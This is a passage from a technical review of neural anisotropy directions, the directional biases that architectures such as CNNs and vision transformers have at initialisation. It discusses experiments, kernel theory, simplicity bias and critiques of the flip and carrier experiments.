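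The resulting directions were much noisier. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the power iteration and to second derivatives that are orders of magnitude smaller than the gradients. The printed algorithm has another possible weakness, which is that it averages J over the random networks instead of JᵀJ. In the linear pooling model, every entry of J is proportional to a weight with mean zero, so J averages to zero and only sampling noise remains. If the group's code follows the printed version, similar cancellations may have added to the noise in real networks.

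For LeNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the first few directions from the two algorithms had similar spectra. This agreement is encouraging because the lemma does not require the two matrices to share eigenvectors. Algorithm 2 required too much computation to run on DenseNet-121. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used Algorithm 1 for all their later experiments.

### The directions of four networks

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues published precomputed NADs for LeNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and logistic regression. The first NADs differ so much between the networks that the group calls them a signature of the architecture. Each network's first NADs contain only frequencies at which that network did well in the Fourier accuracy maps. This agreement is a useful check because the maps, unlike the NADs, come from trained networks.

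A covariance matrix concentrated near the diagonal, like LeNet's, tends to have wave-like eigenvectors. Suppose a row of D pixels wraps around, and the gradient at each pixel has a correlation of 1/2 with the gradients at its two neighbours and none with the others. The eigenvectors are then exactly the Fourier waves, and the eigenvalue at frequency k is 1 + cos(2πk/D), which falls from 2 for uniform brightness to 0 for the pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. LeNet has no padding, so its actual covariance matrix also depends on distance from the border.

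Each ResNet-18 NAD is a comb of many frequencies, so the network is not necessarily biased toward any one of them alone. The large step in Algorithm 1 probably makes the combs sharper, because when the input is a bright pixel on a blank background, only the border disturbs the repetition that the strides create.

The NADs of DenseNet-121 do not run steadily from low to high frequency, so assuming that every CNN learns smooth patterns most easily would give the wrong order for this network.

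### Accuracy and training time along the ranking

The main evidence for the method is a repeat of the D(v) experiment, in which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took v from each network's own NADs, with ε = 1 and σ = 3. Test accuracy fell monotonically as the NAD index increased, whereas it had not varied monotonically with frequency when v came from the Fourier basis. Algorithm 1 uses no training data or labels, so the result is a successful prediction about trained networks, even if the theory behind the method has gaps.

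In networks whose eigenvalues fell faster, accuracy dropped at an earlier index and more steeply. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had the strongest bias, even though they do best on real photographs. VGG-11 generalised on only a few of its NADs. The comparison covers only a few architectures, so it supports a general trend but not a formula for predicting accuracy from eigenvalues.

Training time also increased with the NAD index, as LeNet and ResNet-18 both converged slowly along their late NADs. Training time is closer to the quantity in Lemma 2 than test accuracy is.

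Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write that NADs completely characterise a network's performance when a single feature separates the classes. This claim goes further than their experiment, which tested only the NADs. The expected power vᵀCv can't predict accuracy for every v. Suppose a network can use only u₁, and let v = (u₁ + u_D)/√2. This v has half the power of u₁, but on D(v) the signal along u₁ is 0.71 and the noise along u₁ has a standard deviation of 3 × 0.71 ≈ 2.12, so the best possible accuracy is about 63%. If v were instead a single NAD with half the power of u₁, a network might well reach 100%, because D(v) would have no noise along the direction it uses. Noise along the directions a network uses also made random directions look alike.

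Movahedi and colleagues tested the ranking on data with no unusual spread along the discriminative direction. In D(v) at σ = 3, by contrast, the images vary much less along v than along any other direction. In the newer dataset, the projection onto the chosen direction u follows a normal distribution, as do the projections onto other directions. For the linear task, its standard deviation was 0.9, against 1 in every other direction. The label in this task depends on which side of a threshold the projection falls, and in two harder versions it depends on the square or the sine of the projection.

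The MLP did about equally well for every u. The accuracy of LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer followed the eigenvalue of u in all three tasks. So the ranking also holds for a network without ordinary convolutional layers and for boundaries that are not hyperplanes.

### Cost

A reviewer of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues objected that the method requires a lot of computation, especially for larger images. The group replied that the method is generally very fast and scales to very large inputs, and that the properties of interest lie in the first few NADs, which take less time to compute. The number of classes doesn't matter, because the method replaces the final layer with a single output.

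The reply is reasonable for small images. With 10,000 networks and two evaluations per pixel, Algorithm 1 needs about 20 million forward passes. Training one network on D(v) for 20 epochs takes 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one, this is equivalent to about 600,000 forward passes. Training on all 1,024 directions of a known basis would therefore take about 30 times as much computation as Algorithm 1, which also finds the basis. Movahedi and colleagues ran all their experiments, including estimates from 10,000 networks, on a single Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017.

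The reviewer has a point about larger images. The same review suggested trying ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. These have 16 times as many pixels as 32 × 32 images, so each network needs 16 times as many evaluations, and each evaluation takes about 16 times as much computation. With the same number of networks, the total computation is about 256 times greater. Ten thousand gradients also can't determine 16,384 directions, so a full ranking would need more networks.

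Computing only the first few NADs reduces the number of networks needed, but finite differences still require two evaluations per pixel for each network. Backpropagation gives the whole gradient with about as much computation as three forward passes, whatever the image size. For 32 × 32 images, using it would reduce the computation by a factor of nearly 700, if smooth activations or some other change made the large finite-difference step unnecessary.

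For colour images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues save computation by finding NADs for a single channel and applying each one to red, green and blue separately. This is exact for a linear network, because each colour enters the first layer through its own independent weights.

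## Why the initial preference persists through training

The NADs come from untrained networks with random weights, yet they predict which of the D(v) datasets a network can learn when trained. Researchers have explained this both by replacing the network with a model that is linear in its weights and by working out how the input gradient changes during training.

### The linear approximation

Near its initial weights θ₀, a network behaves approximately like

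f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇_θ f_θ₀(x),

where ∇_θ f lists the slope of the score with respect to each weight. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of the image x, but it is linear in the weights. Training it is therefore like linear regression, with a fixed list of features, ∇_θ f_θ₀(x), for each image. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such lists:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f_θ₀(x)ᵀ∇_θ f_θ₀(x′).

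For certain initialisation schemes, the approximation becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide, and the kernel then stays constant throughout training. In that limit, the untrained network predicts what the trained one will learn because the features never change.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, used this approximation to derive the NADs. They define the alignment of a target function g with the kernel as

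α(g) = E[g(x) Θ(x, x′) g(x′)] = ‖E[g(x)∇_θ f_θ₀(x)]‖²,

where x and x′ are independent images. Alignment has a direct meaning for training. Suppose the network's initial output is negligible, and gradient descent minimises half the squared error over unlimited data. Then α(g) is the rate at which E[f(x)g(x)], the overlap between the output and the target, starts to grow.

A kernel method also needs more data to learn a target with low alignment. The standard bound on test error grows with the target's kernel norm, and the squared norm is at least ‖g‖⁴/α(g), where ‖g‖² is the average of g². High alignment does not guarantee a small norm, because a target can be well aligned overall and still have a small component that the kernel hardly represents.

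### The alignment of a linear target

For images of standard Gaussian noise and a linear target g_u(x) = uᵀx, Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper gives

α(g_u) = ‖E[J(x)] u‖².

Here J is the mixed derivative that Algorithm 2 uses, and the average runs over images.

The proof uses Stein's lemma, E[h(x)x] = E[∇h(x)], which holds for standard Gaussian x and smooth h. For example, in one dimension with h(x) = x³, both sides equal 3. If h is the derivative of the score with respect to one weight, then E[h(x)uᵀx] equals the entry of E[J]u for that weight. The alignment is the sum of the squares of these entries over all weights.

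In this approximation, the NADs are the right singular vectors of E[J], which are perpendicular unit vectors ordered by how much the matrix stretches them. For logistic regression, J is the identity matrix, so every direction has an alignment of 1. For the linear pooling model, alignment again ranks the frequencies by m²[ℓ].

Here ‖E[J]u‖² equals an initial learning speed, whereas in the original argument for NADs the mixed derivative J appeared only in an upper bound on training speed, through ‖Jv‖.

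Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues evaluated J at a single blank image and found that averaging over images made no significant difference. They also replaced ReLU with GELU, which avoids ReLU's irregular switching.

### Correct order, wrong accuracy

To test the theorem, the group trained networks and their linear approximations on D(u), with u taken from the computed NADs. They used 10,000 training images and set ε = σ = 1, so that the images have identity covariance and the label is exactly uᵀx, as the theorem assumes. The only difference from the theorem's assumptions is that the component along u is ±1 instead of Gaussian.

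The CNNs did better on directions with high alignment than on those with low alignment, as the theorem predicts. They also scored well above their linear approximations, even though the directions came from the linear theory.

The gap was reversed on another set of tasks, where the linear approximations were more accurate than the networks. For each task, the group labelled the CIFAR-10 photographs by the sign of one of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are functions ordered by the kernel from easiest to hardest to learn. Both kinds of model did worse on later eigenfunctions. So the kernel can predict the order of difficulty without predicting the accuracy or which kind of model will do better. Ortiz Jimenez adds in his thesis that the approximation works best when the learned weights stay close to their initial values.

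A fixed kernel can't be the full explanation, though, because the kernels of real networks change a great deal. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tracked how well the top 50 eigenvectors of the kernel could reproduce the labels of a two-class version of CIFAR-10. They projected the list of labels onto those eigenvectors and divided the projection's length by the length of the whole list:

| Network | Before training | After training |
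|---|---|---|
| MLP | 26.0% | 63.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.7% | 96.7% |

Training LeNet on the 500th eigenfunction increased the kernel's alignment with that function much more than with any other, and its relative alignments with the others hardly changed. The kernel adapts to the task and otherwise mostly keeps its initial order of preference.

This adaptation can make generalisation worse. When ResNet-18 trained on the 400th eigenfunction, a linear model using the network's final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than one using the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower. The kernel had adapted to the training examples rather than to the eigenfunction used to label them. Something similar may happen on D(v) when v is an unfavourable direction, but this experiment doesn't settle the question because it used photographs and eigenfunctions.

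### How the input gradient changes

Movahedi and colleagues study how training changes the input-gradient covariance. Their average geometry, G, is this covariance averaged over images of Gaussian noise as well as over random weights. Gₜ is the same quantity for networks trained for a time t from different starting weights. They define the data covariance as S = Σ xxᵀ, summed over the training images but not divided by their number, so uᵀSu is the sum of the images' squared projections on u.

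They proved two theorems about the rate at which G changes at the very start of training with the squared loss:

- For a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the rate becomes proportional to S as the layer's width and the number of pixels grow (Theorem 3.1).
- For a linear network with one convolutional layer, global average pooling and a final layer, the rate becomes proportional to GSG as the number of kernels grows (Theorem 3.2).

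"Proportional" means that the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, approaches 1 in absolute value. A fully connected network has G proportional to the identity matrix, so GSG is then a multiple of S and one formula covers both cases. (A lemma in the proof of Theorem 3.1 assumes that the angle between a random vector and a fixed one is uniformly distributed, which is false in high dimensions. Correcting it changes only the constants in front of S.)

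A short calculation for the convolutional case shows where GSG comes from. The network's input gradient is g = Bβ. The fixed matrix B represents sliding a kernel over the image and averaging the results, and β is a sum of the kernels weighted by the final layer. With many kernels, gradient descent initially changes g at the rate

dg/dt ≈ cG(b − Sg),

where c is a positive constant and b = Σ yx is the sum of the training images multiplied by their labels. The rate of change of ggᵀ, averaged over random weights, is then −2cGSG. The term with b drops out because g is zero on average.

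The minus sign is easy to miss because the theorems use absolute similarity. A random network produces random outputs, which the squared loss pushes towards zero, so the network at first loses some of its random response to the directions along which the data vary. Movahedi and colleagues prove that the labels have no effect on the average at this point for any network with a random linear final layer. GSG therefore doesn't describe how a network learns to classify.

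The learning comes from the term cGb. When D(v) contains many images, b points almost exactly along v. If v is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the network's response to v initially grows at a rate proportional to λ. The preference persists because every update to g passes through the fixed matrix B. The network cannot respond to a direction that B removes entirely, however long it trains.

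### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the input space has only two directions, the architecture responds weakly to the second, and the data vary more along the second:

G = [1, 0; 0, 0.01] and S = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 4],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Then

GSG = [1, 0.005; 0.005, 0.0004].

In a fully connected network, the geometry would change four times as much along the second direction as along the first, following S. With this G, it changes only 1/2,500 as much along the second direction as along the first. The small eigenvalue enters twice, so the variance of the data along the second direction would have to be 10,000 times the variance along the first for the two changes to be equal.

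G appears only once in the response to the labels. If b is equally strong in both directions, the network initially learns the second 100 times more slowly than the first. A small eigenvalue therefore delays learning but doesn't prevent it. Whether the network learns that direction depends on how long it trains and what else it can fit in the meantime.

### The geometric invariance hypothesis

Movahedi and colleagues conjecture that the change in G at initialisation is close to proportional to GSG for neural networks in general. Under their geometric invariance hypothesis, which extends the idea to the whole of training, the geometry changes only in the directions where G has large eigenvalues and stays nearly constant in the others. Neither statement has been proved beyond the simple networks in the theorems. "Nearly constant" is also a matter of degree, because the hypothesis sets no threshold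 for a large eigenvalue.

They tested the first conjecture on a version of CIFAR-10 with two classes, animals and everything else. Early in training, Gₜ became more similar to GSG in LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and it was considerably more similar to GSG than to S alone. In the MLP, it was almost equally similar to both. The pattern also appeared when they gave the photographs random labels, as expected if the labels play no part in the early change.

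They compare these similarities with the value of about 0.02 expected for random vectors with 3,072 entries. This baseline is too low, because covariance matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so even unrelated ones tend to be more similar than random vectors. For example, the identity matrix has a similarity of 0.1 with any matrix that has 1% of its eigenvalues equal to one and the rest equal to zero. The difference between GSG and S within the same network is better evidence.

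### Testing the hypothesis

ResNet-18's failures to learn the concentric circles on random planes did not show which property of the plane mattered. Movahedi and colleagues therefore compared two planes that shared one favoured axis. When the other axis was also favoured, the network found the circular boundary from different initial weights and with different batches. When the other axis was not favoured, the network missed the signal along it and fitted noise instead.

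In another experiment, Movahedi and colleagues measured the change in geometry directly, using two Gaussian datasets with random labels. The first had covariance proportional to G. The second had the same eigenvalues in reverse order, so the data varied most in the directions where the architecture responds least. The geometry changed very little on the second dataset.

The two-dimensional example predicts this. The largest entry of GSG is 1 if S equals G, and 0.01 if S has G's eigenvalues in reverse order. But the reversed data also have little effect on the network's output, so the network learns slowly from them. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the geometry resists change or the network has hardly begun to learn.

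The label experiments test generalisation instead. The group labelled CIFAR-10 photographs by the side of a hyperplane they fall on, or by the square or the sine of their projection onto u. They ranked the directions by the eigenvalues of GSG. For LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, test accuracy fell along this ranking with all three kinds of label. It fell more sharply for the squared and sine labels, so a network needs a more favourable direction to learn a complicated boundary than a simple one.

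The squared labels are a useful test because they are the same for u and −u. On data symmetric about zero, b is therefore zero on average, and the linear calculation predicts no learning. The ranking still holds with these labels, so the preference extends to problems that the proofs don't cover.

In a more practical test, the group scored each CIFAR-10 training photograph by xᵀGx/‖x‖², which is large for photographs made up mostly of favoured patterns. The score uses no labels and no trained network. ResNet-18 reached 73.2% accuracy when trained on the higher-scoring half of the photographs, a modest gain over the 71.8% it reached when trained on a random half.

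### How long the preference lasts

If the preference comes from the initial weights, long training might erase it. ResNet-18 fit the reversed Gaussian data better as Movahedi and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 images, but more images also meant more weight updates. When they enlarged the batches to keep the number of updates constant, ResNet-18 again had difficulty fitting the data. They conclude that with enough updates, the weights move far enough from their starting point for a later geometry, Gₜ, to replace G.

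This experiment measured only how well the network fitted random labels. Test accuracy was more stable. When the group trained ResNet-18 on Gaussian data with learnable labels, using learning rates from 0.001 to 1, very low rates hurt accuracy and higher ones generally helped, but the network did better on favoured directions at every rate. The ranking also held for a slightly reduced LeNet with about as many weights as its 50,000 training images, so it doesn't depend on having far more weights than examples.

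The benefit of extra updates on the reversed data may also help to explain ResNet-18's perfect accuracy on D(v) with 100,000 images.

Most of the experiments on photographs used networks without normalisation layers, because normalisation makes G hard to compute. Practical versions of ResNet-18 and vision transformers normally include these layers. The concentric circles experiment used a standard ResNet-18, so the preference also occurs with normalisation, but it is less certain that GSG describes normalised networks trained on photographs.

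Movahedi and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only networks with one or two hidden layers and rely on approximations for wide networks and large inputs. Their experiments used about 5,000 images per class and models with at most a few million weights. They make no claims about foundation models, large datasets, regression or reinforcement learning.

### Vision transformers

A simplified model may explain why vision transformers have strongly preferred directions without ordinary convolutions or pooling layers. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch of the image and combines the results through attention, which computes weighted averages. If all the layers are linear and attention weights every patch equally, as it roughly does in many networks before training, the score depends only on the average patch.

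With 4 × 4 patches, a 32 × 32 image has 64 patches, and the input gradient repeats the same 16 numbers in each, so only 16 of the 1,024 directions have any expected power. This network could not separate two classes that differ by a pattern whose sign alternates from one patch to the next. Real transformers have nonlinear layers and unequal attention weights, which give some power to the other directions. The measured G has the periodic structure that this calculation predicts.

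### Diffusion models reverse the order

In *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025) applied the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Such a network outputs an image-sized vector F, so they defined the average geometry as the average of FFᵀ over random weights. They trained a convolutional model and a transformer on small datasets whose images varied along only one direction.

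The initial geometry again predicted performance after training, but in the opposite order. Both models did best when the data lay along directions with small eigenvalues. Rotating images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces to reduce their alignment with the geometry also brought the distribution of generated images substantially closer to that of the real images.

The linear case that Floros and colleagues analyse suggests why the order reverses. A classifier can succeed by responding to one direction, but a denoiser has to produce the correct output along every direction, including those its architecture makes slow to learn. Learning along the slowest direction speeds up if the data vary along it, because the inputs there are larger. They caution that their set-up is not directly comparable with the classification experiments and leave the relation between the two results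 open. A direction is therefore preferred only relative to a task, although the initial geometry is informative in both classification and denoising.

### The average gradient outer product

Other research studies a matrix much like G, but computed from trained networks. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues average ∇f∇fᵀ over the training data for a single trained network and call the result the average gradient outer product (AGOP). The AGOP reflects what one network has learned, whereas G reflects the architecture because it averages over many random networks. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) notes that surprisingly few samples are enough for the AGOP to resemble the same matrix computed from the target function.

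Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that, in every layer of a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP with respect to that layer's input, where W is the layer's weight matrix. They call this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz. The first layer shows why it is plausible. If f(x) = h(Wx), then ∇f = Wᵀ∇h, so the AGOP is WᵀMW, where M is the average of ∇h∇hᵀ. The ansatz is exact when M is a multiple of the identity matrix.

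On four tasks classifying photographs of faces, the correlation between the two first-layer matrices was at least 0.97. On 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. The first layer's weights started near zero to reduce the influence of initialization, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether an initial preference persists.

They also show how much the geometry of a fully connected network can change. In one experiment, the network learned to separate planes from trucks using only 553 photographs, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. It fitted the training set almost perfectly, but its test accuracy stayed at about 80%. With further training, the AGOP became concentrated on the star's pixels and test accuracy rose to 99.4%. This is compatible with the geometric invariance hypothesis, because a fully connected network has no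 disfavoured directions in which its geometry would stay constant.

The ansatz is an approximation. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) states it with the AGOP raised to a power, usually one half. The paper notes that the similarity between WᵀW and this power is typically high but below 1, and that it depends on the initialisation, architecture, data and training procedure. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a case in which WᵀW is almost uncorrelated with every positive power of the AGOP.

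*Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, the version published in *Science* in 2024, reports in its abstract that the AGOP also captures the features learned by convolutional networks and transformers. One could therefore test the invariance hypothesis directly by training ResNet-18 on D(v) with an unfavourable v, computing the network's AGOP, and expressing it in the basis of NADs. If the hypothesis is right, most of the AGOP should lie in the early NADs, and its leading eigenvectors would show which noise patterns the network had fitted instead of v.

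## Which features CNNs select in natural images

A network that misses the discriminative direction in D(v) has only noise left to fit. Photographs contain class information along many directions, which a network can combine nonlinearly, so a bias that determines whether it learns D(v) might matter little for photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding an artificial class signal to the training images along chosen NADs and, separately, by rearranging the images so that content along favoured directions moved to disfavoured ones. They write in their blog post that they have no definite answer yet for complex datasets but believe that NADs matter there too.

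### A class signal in the training images

The artificial signal is called a carrier. The idea comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to make the resulting model fail.

For two classes, the method replaces each training image's coefficient along a NAD, uᵀx, with −ε for one class and +ε for the other. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the carrier needs five directions, each encoding two classes. The red, green and blue channels supply three directions for every NAD. Two consecutive NADs, numbers i and i + 1, therefore supply six, one more than necessary. One possible assignment, with ε = 0.05 as in the experiment, is:

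| Direction | Class at −0.05 | Class at +0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| NAD i, red | Airplane | Automobile |
| NAD i, green | Bird | Cat |
| NAD i, blue | Deer | Dog |
| NAD i + 1, red | Frog | Horse |
| NAD i + 1, green | Ship | Truck |

The signal is very faint. A coefficient of 0.05 spread over 1,024 pixels changes a typical pixel by 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. On a 0-to-1 scale, this is less than half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Overwriting the original coefficient can alter the picture more, especially along the first NADs, where photographs have most of their content. The group found these changes easier to see, but they did not affect what the images showed.

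Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say that the carrier makes the training set linearly separable for any ε above zero. This is true if each image's other four carrier coefficients are zero, because a linear classifier can then score each class by one coefficient or its negative and pick the class with the highest score. But the printed formula sets only the coefficient for the image's own pair of classes. If the other four kept their natural values, which can be far larger than 0.05 along the first NADs, the carrier alone would not separate the classes linearly.

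The group trained a new ResNet-18 for 50 epochs on each version of the training set and tested it on the original test images, which have no carrier. Test accuracy was very low when the carrier was on the first NADs and rose gradually to near normal as the carrier moved to the last ones. As the blog post points out, the network generalises here by missing the carrier, whereas in D(v) it generalises by finding v.

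So ResNet-18 can fail to learn a feature that predicts the training labels perfectly and instead learn the much more complicated features of real photographs. The carrier has the same size at every index, so its strength can't explain the difference. However, the evidence comes from only one network and one dataset. Three reviewers asked for other datasets, and the group replied that it didn't have the resources to retrain a network so many times on a larger dataset.

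The experiment also suggests how to poison a dataset for a particular architecture. A small signal would have the most effect if an attacker placed it along the early NADs, which the attacker could compute without the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues see attacks that exploit NADs as the main way their work could be misused.

### What the gradual rise means

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that a network learns to separate the training images using the lowest possible NAD indices. With a carrier at index i, the network would learn useful features from the NADs before i and ignore everything after i.

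A conference reviewer of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues agreed that the network finds early carriers and misses late ones, but objected that this doesn't show anything about the features of CIFAR-10. The reviewer argued that a network that can't find the carrier has to learn the real features, whichever directions they lie along, and expected the same result if a synthetic mixture of Gaussians replaced the photographs.

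The group agreed that other datasets should behave the same way. It argued that the continuous rise in accuracy for carriers in the lower-middle part of the ranking can only be explained by the network using more and more CIFAR-10 features as the carrier moves to later NADs. These features may be nonlinear, but they can depend only on the NADs before the carrier. The reviewer raised the paper's score to a weak accept but remained unconvinced that networks rely on NADs for their performance on real tasks.

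The reviewer's doubt seems justified, because the gradual rise has other possible explanations. For example, networks take longer to learn signals along later NADs, so with a later carrier the network has more time to learn image features before the carrier brings the loss close to zero. Accuracy would then rise gradually even if those features were spread over the whole NAD basis.

Another explanation involves the test images. They have natural content along the carrier's directions, and a network that has learned to read the carrier will misread this content. Suppose a two-class network computes the score e + 20c, where e is +1 or −1 and always gives the right class from the image features, and c is the coefficient along the carrier. In training, c is ±0.05, so both parts contribute equally. In clean test images, c varies around zero:

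| Standard deviation of c in test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 84% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% |

The network relies on the carrier equally in all three rows. Photographs have less content along later NADs, and this alone could make accuracy rise with the index.

Setting the carrier coefficients to zero in the test images would remove the effect. One could also test the group's explanation by deleting every NAD after the carrier there. If the network uses only the earlier NADs, its accuracy should stay the same.

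### Simplicity bias

The carrier experiment is relevant to the common belief that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions over complicated ones. A network with this simplicity bias would separate two classes with a flat boundary if it could, even if a curved one also worked. Many researchers think the bias helps generalisation, but it can also do harm. According to a summary by FlyScholarsCS (2021), *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) studies networks that learn a simple linear solution even when a nonlinear one would generalise better.

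Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) constructed a counterexample in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*. They divided CIFAR-10 into two classes, the first five categories and the last five, and gave every photograph a fourth channel beyond red, green and blue, containing an image from D(v) with the same label. A network could therefore classify the data from the photograph, which requires a complicated boundary, or from the extra channel, which requires only a hyperplane. To find out which one a trained network used, they tested it with part of the input missing.

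An MLP always used the linear channel, as simplicity bias predicts. It has no preferred directions, so v should make no difference to it. LeNet and ResNet-18 also used only the linear channel when v was one of their first NADs, but when v was a late NAD they used only the photographs, even though the linear channel would have given higher test accuracy.

Neither CNN seemed able to combine the two sources, and both switched abruptly from one to the other as the NAD index increased. The index at which they switched has no general meaning, because the researchers chose the noise in the extra channel to make the change clear (σ = 3 for the MLP and ResNet-18, and σ = 1 for LeNet).

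The abrupt switch is hard to reconcile with the group's account of the carrier experiment. If ResNet-18 used every image feature that came before the artificial signal in the NAD ranking, it should rely on the photographs more and more as v moved to later NADs. The two experiments differ in their number of classes and in the noise around the signal, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Natural content along the carrier could also affect accuracy only in the earlier experiment, because the signal had its own channel in the later one. This would help explain why the change was gradual in the earlier experiment and abrupt in the later one.

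Movahedi and colleagues ran a similar test on synthetic data in which two features each determined the class. The linear feature was a shift of ±ε along a direction u₁. The nonlinear feature placed each class on a circle of a different radius, as in their concentric circles experiment. They always put the circles in a plane spanned by directions that the architecture favoured, and varied u₁ from favoured to disfavoured directions.

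When u₁ was a favoured direction, the networks classified perfectly from the linear feature and did no better than chance from the circular one. As u₁ became less favoured, they gradually came to rely on the circular feature. Movahedi and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias holds when the architecture responds about equally strongly to both features but can fail when its response to the simpler one is weak.

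A network learns quickly from the patterns it responds to strongly. For a CNN, the speed depends on both the shape of the boundary and its direction, while for an MLP it depends only on the shape. A CNN may therefore find a flat boundary in a disfavoured direction harder to learn than a curved one in favoured directions, but these results do not mean that CNNs learn complicated boundaries more easily in general. Because difficulty depends on the architecture, calling a feature simple without naming the architecture can be misleading.

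### Reversing photographs in the NAD basis

The earlier experiments placed artificial features along chosen directions, so they don't establish whether the features of photographs lie along the directions CNNs favour. The flip experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues addresses this.

They wrote each image as a weighted sum of NADs and reversed the order of the weights. The coefficient of the first NAD went to the last, the coefficient of the second went to the second-last, and so on. If U is the matrix with the NADs as its columns, the new image is

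x′ = U flip(Uᵀx).

For example, if the NADs are the four Fourier vectors, ordered from lowest to highest frequency, the row (5, 2, 1, 0) has coefficients 4, 2√2, √2 and 2. Reversing them gives 2, √2, 2√2 and 4, which produces the row (4, 1, 2, −3). The original row falls steadily, while the new one is jagged. Both have length √30, and reversing the new row's coefficients restores the original.

The flip preserves the distance between every pair of images, so it loses no information about the classes. A classifier without preferred directions, such as an MLP, should do equally well on either version. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues flipped both the training and the test images and trained several CNNs with the same settings as on the originals. Training error was about 0% in both cases, but test accuracy was much lower on the flipped images. They plotted the accuracies without listing the numbers.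 Their published code covers the carrier experiment but does not list the flip.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude from this result that CNNs generalise on photographs because their NADs match the features of photographs. They suggest that researchers have built the right biases into these architectures over the years. The blog post adds that most CNNs' NADs lie mainly at low spatial frequencies, where photographs also have most of their content.

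### Locality and translation

The anonymous review from FlyScholarsCS points out that the flip changes more than the alignment with NADs. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are related, and a shape keeps its meaning when it appears in a different place. Convolutions exploit both properties. After the flip, each pixel is a weighted sum of many original pixels, so a small kernel no longer covers a small part of the scene. Moving an object in the original may change pixels throughout the flipped image instead of moving a pattern within it.

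This objection is serious because a CNN can depend on these properties without having any preferred directions. One example is a network of stacked convolutions that wrap around the image, without pooling or strides. A random rotation in the space of all images would still destroy the local patterns that its small kernels are designed to detect, and its test accuracy would very probably fall. A fall in accuracy after such a rotation is therefore not enough to show a directional bias.

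FlyScholarsCS proposes a control that swaps directions with similar NAD scores. This would disturb the spatial structure but keep the image content about equally aligned with the NADs. If accuracy fell as much as in the flip experiment, the loss of spatial structure would be the likely cause. If it hardly fell, the case for NADs would be much stronger.

The choice of swaps matters. In a one-dimensional Fourier basis, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency might well have similar scores. Exchanging them at every frequency only mirrors the row and shifts each wave by a quarter of a cycle. If the original row moves right, the new one moves left, so the swap preserves the translation structure. Random rotations within blocks of, say, 32 neighbouring NADs would be more likely to destroy it.

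Another test would keep the spatial structure and change only the frequencies. Multiplying a 32 × 32 image by a chessboard of +1s and −1s leaves every pixel in its place but adds 16 to both components of every frequency. Uniform brightness becomes the finest diagonal pattern, and that pattern becomes uniform brightness. Moving the original by one pixel still moves the new image by one pixel, but also reverses all its signs. A large fall in accuracy would be good evidence that CNNs depend on the low frequencies of photographs. The test would suit LeNet better than ResNet-18, because ResNet-18 favors a comb of frequencies spaced four apart, which is unchanged by a shift of 16.

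The label experiments by Movahedi and colleagues avoid the objection in another way, by changing only the photographs' labels. Test accuracy still fell when the labels depended on disfavoured directions, which shows that CNNs learn such directions poorly from photographs. Because the labels were artificial, the experiments do not show that real categories such as cats and trucks differ mainly along favoured directions.

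The conference reviewer suggested taking a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, finding a test image with small components along two of the first NADs, and checking whether flipping or deleting one of those components changed the prediction. The group replied that this would not work because virtually no CIFAR-10 image has small components along those directions. Deleting large components would change how the image looks, so a changed prediction would be less surprising.

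### Removing directions from photographs

Movahedi and colleagues tested the importance of natural features by removing some of them. They looked for directions along which the photographs vary a lot but the architecture responds weakly. If S is the data covariance and G the average geometry, these are the directions v with the highest ratio

vᵀSv / vᵀGv.

For example, a direction with variance 4 and expected power 0.01 has a ratio of 400, while one with variance 1 and expected power 1 has a ratio of 1. The group made the directions perpendicular to each other, removed those with the highest ratios from both the training and test images, and trained networks on what remained. For comparison, they removed random directions that accounted for a similar amount of variance. The networks again had to distinguish animals from everything else.

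Removing disfavoured directions reduced the accuracy of LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer less than removing random directions did. So these networks make less use of disfavoured directions, even when those directions account for as much of the variation between photographs as the random ones. This supports the claim that NADs affect which natural features a network uses. The removal test also has an advantage over the flip because it leaves the remaining content where it was.

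The removed directions may still contain little information about the classes that any classifier could use. One could check this by computing the directions for ResNet-18, removing them, and training an MLP on the same images. If the MLP lost much more accuracy than ResNet-18, the directions must contain useful information that ResNet-18 does not use. If both lost little, the result would be due more to the photographs than to the architecture.

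### Choosing training photographs

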